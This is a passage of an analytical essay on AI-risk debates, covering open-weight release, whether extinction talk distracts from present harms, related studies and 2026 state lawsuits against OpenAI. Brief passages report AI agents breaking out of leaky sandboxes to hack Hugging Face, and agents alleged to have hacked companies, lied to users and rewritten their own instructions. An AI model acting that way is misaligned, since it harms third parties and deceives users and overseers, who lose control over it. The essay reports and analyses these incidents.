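The dispute over open release is harder for Bengio because here a measure against catastrophic risks may directly worsen present harms. Developers release a model openly when they publish its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. LeCun has campaigned for open release for years. In the FAQ, Bengio proposed withholding the weights and code of the most powerful general systems, and some of the engineering tricks behind them.

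He gave his reasons in answers 7, 19 and 20. He first compared AI to other dangerous technologies, noting that society does not let everyone own nuclear material, and quoted Hinton's question, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" He agreed that many safe AI systems of similar ability would help to defend against a rogue one, so he wanted to restrict only those that developers could not show to be safe. But he said that whoever first built a much more intelligent system would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He wanted international organisations to develop such systems, combining the roles of the nuclear inspectorate IAEA and the physics laboratory CERN. He accepted that less sharing would slow research.

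LeCun answered the concern about misuse by saying that good people would have the more powerful AI. Byrnes replied that this fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI that stays good. LeCun's answer also assumes that defence is about as easy as attack. That may be true of hate speech on a social network, where the defender can delete a post, but a virus spreads faster than people can distribute a vaccine.

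The strongest argument for openness concerns present harms. The *Noema* essay warned that limits on open release could hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Independent researchers can examine an open model for bias without asking its maker's permission, and a small company can build on it without depending on a rival. Restricting the best models to a few organisations would also add to the concentration of power that worried Bengio, unless those organisations were truly public. International bodies might solve the problem, but governments would have to create them and then persuade the leading companies and countries to give up their advantage.

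The evidence from present harms is mixed, however. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared a flood of fake news, one of the harms on Mitchell's list. According to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers at Cornell University later scored the credibility of the model's text out of 10. A half-sized version that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72, and the full version scored 6.91. The smaller version already made most of the same deception possible, so withholding the full one prevented little. This is a reason not to exaggerate the danger of each new model, but such a small difference between two early text generators is poor evidence about models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

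The argument has grown harsher since the debate. In 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a powerful open model, LeCun said the important development was open models catching up with closed ones, not China catching up with the United States. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported on LeCun's keynote at a United Nations event and argued that closed AI was too expensive and too centralized for most countries. The same month, LeCun compared an American block on foreign access to two Anthropic models with banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*).

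In November 2026, LeCun accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". He was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which Amodei said that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user, but can do neither once the weights are public. Anthropic denies ever having sought a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). The company had also come out against blanket bans that July (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*).

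Whatever his motives, Amodei is right that nobody can recall a published model. That is a good reason to test the most powerful models before release, and Bengio's proposal would leave most other systems open. A narrower restriction does less harm to transparency and competition. But the most powerful models also give their owners the most power, so some of the conflict will remain, and here society does have to choose.

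### Who benefits from the alarm

Others shared Mitchell's view that talk of extinction is "great marketing" for AI companies. The *Nature* editorial compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and, as Price quotes it, warned that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". In 2026, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* still described extinction by AI as a story that the industry had imposed.

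Bengio addressed the charge in question 22 of the FAQ, where the skeptic asks whether the whole discussion is hype that serves a clique of experts and a few companies. He replied that he hoped superhuman AI was decades away, but based on recent progress and his knowledge of current research, he saw a "significant non-zero probability" of discovering how to build it within ten years. He noted that more than 100 professors had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. He also conceded part of the charge, warning that policies to prevent catastrophe must not add to the power of a few companies.

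The professors' signatures show that the concern extends well beyond people with a product to sell, but the companies may still gain from it. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the same statement, which Tegmark told The Hub he found "extremely encouraging". A company can profit from a true warning, as a maker of fire alarms does. Price objected when *Nature* questioned the scientists' motives, because he thought attacks on the character of people who warn of a danger are mostly noise unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

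Critics also disagree about what the industry gains. *Nature* thought doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation, but LeCun's accusation against Amodei is that it produces regulation favouring established companies. Mitchell recognised both possibilities in 2023. When Griffiths remarked that companies were calling for regulation, she replied that they sometimes lobbied against it as well. By October 2026, LeCun no longer thought the talk was even good for business. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called AI executives' claims that their products could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This is the opposite of Mitchell's original remark, but it is compatible with LeCun's accusation against Amodei, since frightening the public could drive away customers and still lead to a law against rivals.

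### Mitchell and LeCun since the debate

Neither of the skeptics appears to have changed position on existential risk. In a March 2026 interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell said that science fiction had led people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. She complained that well-known figures were describing AI as devious and scheming, and that politicians believed them and were "making policy around that". She made the same charge in 2023, but here the people being misled are legislators.

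But Mitchell had become more worried about present harms. She was surprised by how fast AI had taken off and disturbed that old fears had "indeed come to pass". She mentioned the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned decades ago that people would trust machines too much and give up control to them in harmful ways. Before the debate, she had rejected the idea that people would hand every decision to AI, because she did not expect AI to become capable enough. Weizenbaum's fear requires only that people overestimate machines, but sharing it still brings her somewhat closer to Tegmark, who thought that people had already begun gradually handing over decisions.

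Other skeptics now state the distraction objection more strongly than Mitchell did. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had already made AI's existing harms worse.

LeCun, who has left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Less than two weeks later, he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing down development, according to a report from Seoul (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He again compared AI to aircraft, saying that with proper safety standards AI would be safer to develop than a jet.

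One part of LeCun's case has become harder to defend. In 2023, he told The Hub that engineers would keep early systems "in the sandbox", a closed environment where they could test a program and turn it off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, that such incidents were "totally preventable", and that the sandboxes had been "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but his confidence in 2023 rested on engineers taking the necessary care, and by his own account engineers at a leading laboratory had not. Bengio had answered that argument in question 14 of the FAQ, writing that people may build something dangerous because they do not realize it is unsafe.

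## Studies of whether the distraction happens

Talk of extinction could crowd out individuals' concern about present harms, press and public attention to them, or the laws, funding and expertise that institutions devote to them. It could affect some of these without affecting the others. Someone who reads about rogue AI may worry about biased hiring as much as before, even if a newspaper drops a story about biased hiring and a legislature postpones a bill on it. Mitchell complained mainly about attention in 2023 and about legislators in 2026, but the best evidence is about individuals.

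### Individual concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the objection with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

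One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants in the February experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the May experiment rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and those in the June experiment rated all three.

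If the distraction objection holds for individuals, headlines about extinction should lower the ratings for immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
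| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, adjusted here for the total of 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. The only significant change was in February, when people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

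The fall in perceived impact in May just missed statistical significance, and it did not reappear in June. The June result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But the June sample included no British participants, who might have reacted differently. Judging by the June figures, any fall on the ten-point scales was probably no larger than about a fifth of a point. The headlines did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely.

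Participants could give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, so the ratings did not require a choice between them. The surveys also included a ranking and a petition for responsible AI development, which come closer to requiring one, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines, whereas Mitchell was worried about a continuing public debate. By February 2024, even the control group had lived through months of warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already made people care less about bias, all four groups would have started from that lower level of concern, and the experiment could not have detected the change.

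In a factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together, participants' views of existential and immediate risks were distinct. People can worry about both without thinking that they have anything in common, just as they can with burglary and earthquakes. The experiments therefore support Bengio's claim that nobody has to choose, but not his claims about shared causes and remedies. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi used almost the same phrase as Bengio, saying that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", but the experiments did not test this recommendation.

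Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the distraction objection is weaker. Bengio's claim that alarm about extinction speeds up regulation is also weaker, at least where the pressure has to come from voters. Politicians may still respond to a warning from famous scientists even if it doesn't move most voters.

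A result about individuals therefore cannot settle the question for institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues made this point in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI. They accepted that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but considered it an open question whether distraction affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

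### Press coverage and searches

Existential risk takes up a fairly small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them, compared with 50.6% for societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% for risks to legal rights. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13%, almost twice as often as existential risk.

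This count gives equal weight to a front-page story and a passing mention. The researchers could not collect most of the articles they had found because of paywalls and dead links, and they sorted the risks with a language model that was only moderately accurate. They also pooled articles from January 2022 to October 2024, so the totals don't show whether coverage of bias fell when warnings about extinction multiplied in the spring of 2023. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that the press gives more prominence to misinformation, one of the harms Mitchell wanted it to cover, than academic papers on AI risk do.

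A 2023 analysis examined change over time, using evidence from Google searches, Twitter followers, funding, policies and the history of environmentalism. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people concerned about existential risk than to their critics. The author considered each piece of evidence weak, but thought that together they gave some reason to believe that present harms had not lost attention or resources. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rely heavily on this analysis in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

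For the searches, the author used data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For ten of the topics, the author could not distinguish the effect from zero.

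The author concluded that attention to present harms had not suffered, with copyright as the one possible exception. But the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.24 to −0.02. That effect is small, and searches for both topics were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. This fits Häggström's condition that AI ethics can gain if total attention grows. However, ChatGPT's launch had drawn people to almost every AI-related subject, so the growth may have had little to do with extinction. The author also admitted that the statistical model probably left out other influences on both kinds of search.

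Emily Bender had the largest positive estimate, at 0.4. She and other advocates of AI ethics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of these advocates were prominent critics of the talk about extinction, and people may have looked them up to follow the quarrel rather than out of interest in issues like biased hiring.

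### Money and laws

Funding for work on present harms did not fall sharply. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over what period.

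Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the alarm. The figures also cover only a few donors and recipients. They cannot show whether the grants would have been larger without the extinction debate, or whether researchers and officials moved from one subject to the other. There is less evidence about expertise than about any other part of institutional effort.

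The record on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

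Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for Mitchell's side. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise present harms, but thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle them best. This division of work is reasonable only if those governments and bodies do address present harms.

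Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, are more critical. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), they argue that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI left a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers had documented and the hypothetical dangers that governments discussed. They reviewed 167 papers published from 2018 to 2023 and sorted the risks and harms in them into 14 categories. Bias and discrimination were especially common subjects, and the papers also covered the exploitation of workers and damage to the environment.

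The review is good evidence that governments had plenty of present harms to discuss, but it does not measure what they actually discussed. The researchers did not count the topics on official agendas or compare them with earlier years, so the gap could be older than the alarm about extinction. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues trace it partly to private interests and geopolitical priorities, which would influence governments even if nobody mentioned extinction.

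Some opponents of the distraction objection point out that few environmentalists complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss. The 2023 analysis calls this unconvincing because few environmentalists care only about present damage, and those who do also complain about where attention goes. Air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, shows how hard it is to tell whether the distraction happens. Its share of deaths has fallen over the past three decades as concern about climate change grew, but it might have fallen faster if governments had been less occupied with the climate.

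### Testing the argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues tried to evaluate the objection as a formal argument. The first premise of their version is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that these four effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they considered whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

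Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this better than fear of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but they were already powerful, and executives in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. As for framing, companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took image generation offline.

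They used California's legislation as an example. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. The catastrophic-risk bill did not distract him from present problems. But a skeptic could reply that legislators spent time on it that they might have used to regulate hiring software, so the example does not rule out that they were distracted.

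Swoboda and colleagues also rejected the second premise, because attention to one kind of risk may increase attention to another. They conceded there could be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning training data might be a priority for someone worried about bias but useless to someone worried about rogue AI. Overall, they judged the objection "largely unsupported".

That verdict is fair for the argument they examined, but Mitchell's argument was simpler. In an April 2024 interview that they quote, she said that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Her claim could be true even if executives had no influence and investment had not changed. It requires only that attention is limited, which is also a premise of the *Noema* essay. Their evidence against this premise is the same 2023 analysis of searches and funding,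 so their paper is not an independent test. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By late 2026, American states were taking legal action over both kinds of risk. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks, according to the Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, fifteen states demanded that the company preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding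 Transparency From OpenAI*.

At least eight states sued OpenAI in October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accused ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others. The lawsuits also covered AI agents that had hacked other companies, lied to users and written themselves new instructions. Idaho's complaint lists lost loved ones alongside "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

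Five of the states that sued in October (Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska) had also signed the July breach letter, as had Florida. The same officials were therefore acting on both harm to users and loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction objection. They used the same consumer protection laws for both, so those laws may turn out to remedy both. The states allege that both problems arose because OpenAI neglected safety in pursuit of profit. But these are accusations, and a court could accept the claims about children and reject the ones about rogue agents.

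The harms in these lawsuits also differ somewhat from the ones Mitchell was worried about. As Fortune describes them, the complaints concern children, self-harm, violence and deceptive marketing, but not discrimination. The alleged deception is by the company about its product, not political disinformation. Some present harms can be neglected even when present harms as a whole get plenty of attention.

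The cases also cannot show what the states would have done if nobody had warned of extinction. The warnings may have helped the states by making it easier to portray OpenAI as reckless. But Florida sued before the Hugging Face breach, and states had already brought similar cases against social media companies. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users. With that precedent, attorneys general had good reason to sue a chatbot company whatever they thought about extinction. Without the debate over extinction, they might have sued earlier or included claims of discrimination. To find out, researchers would need to compare governments that had the same experience with chatbots but heard different amounts about extinction. That will be difficult because ChatGPT and the warnings reached most governments within a few months of each other.
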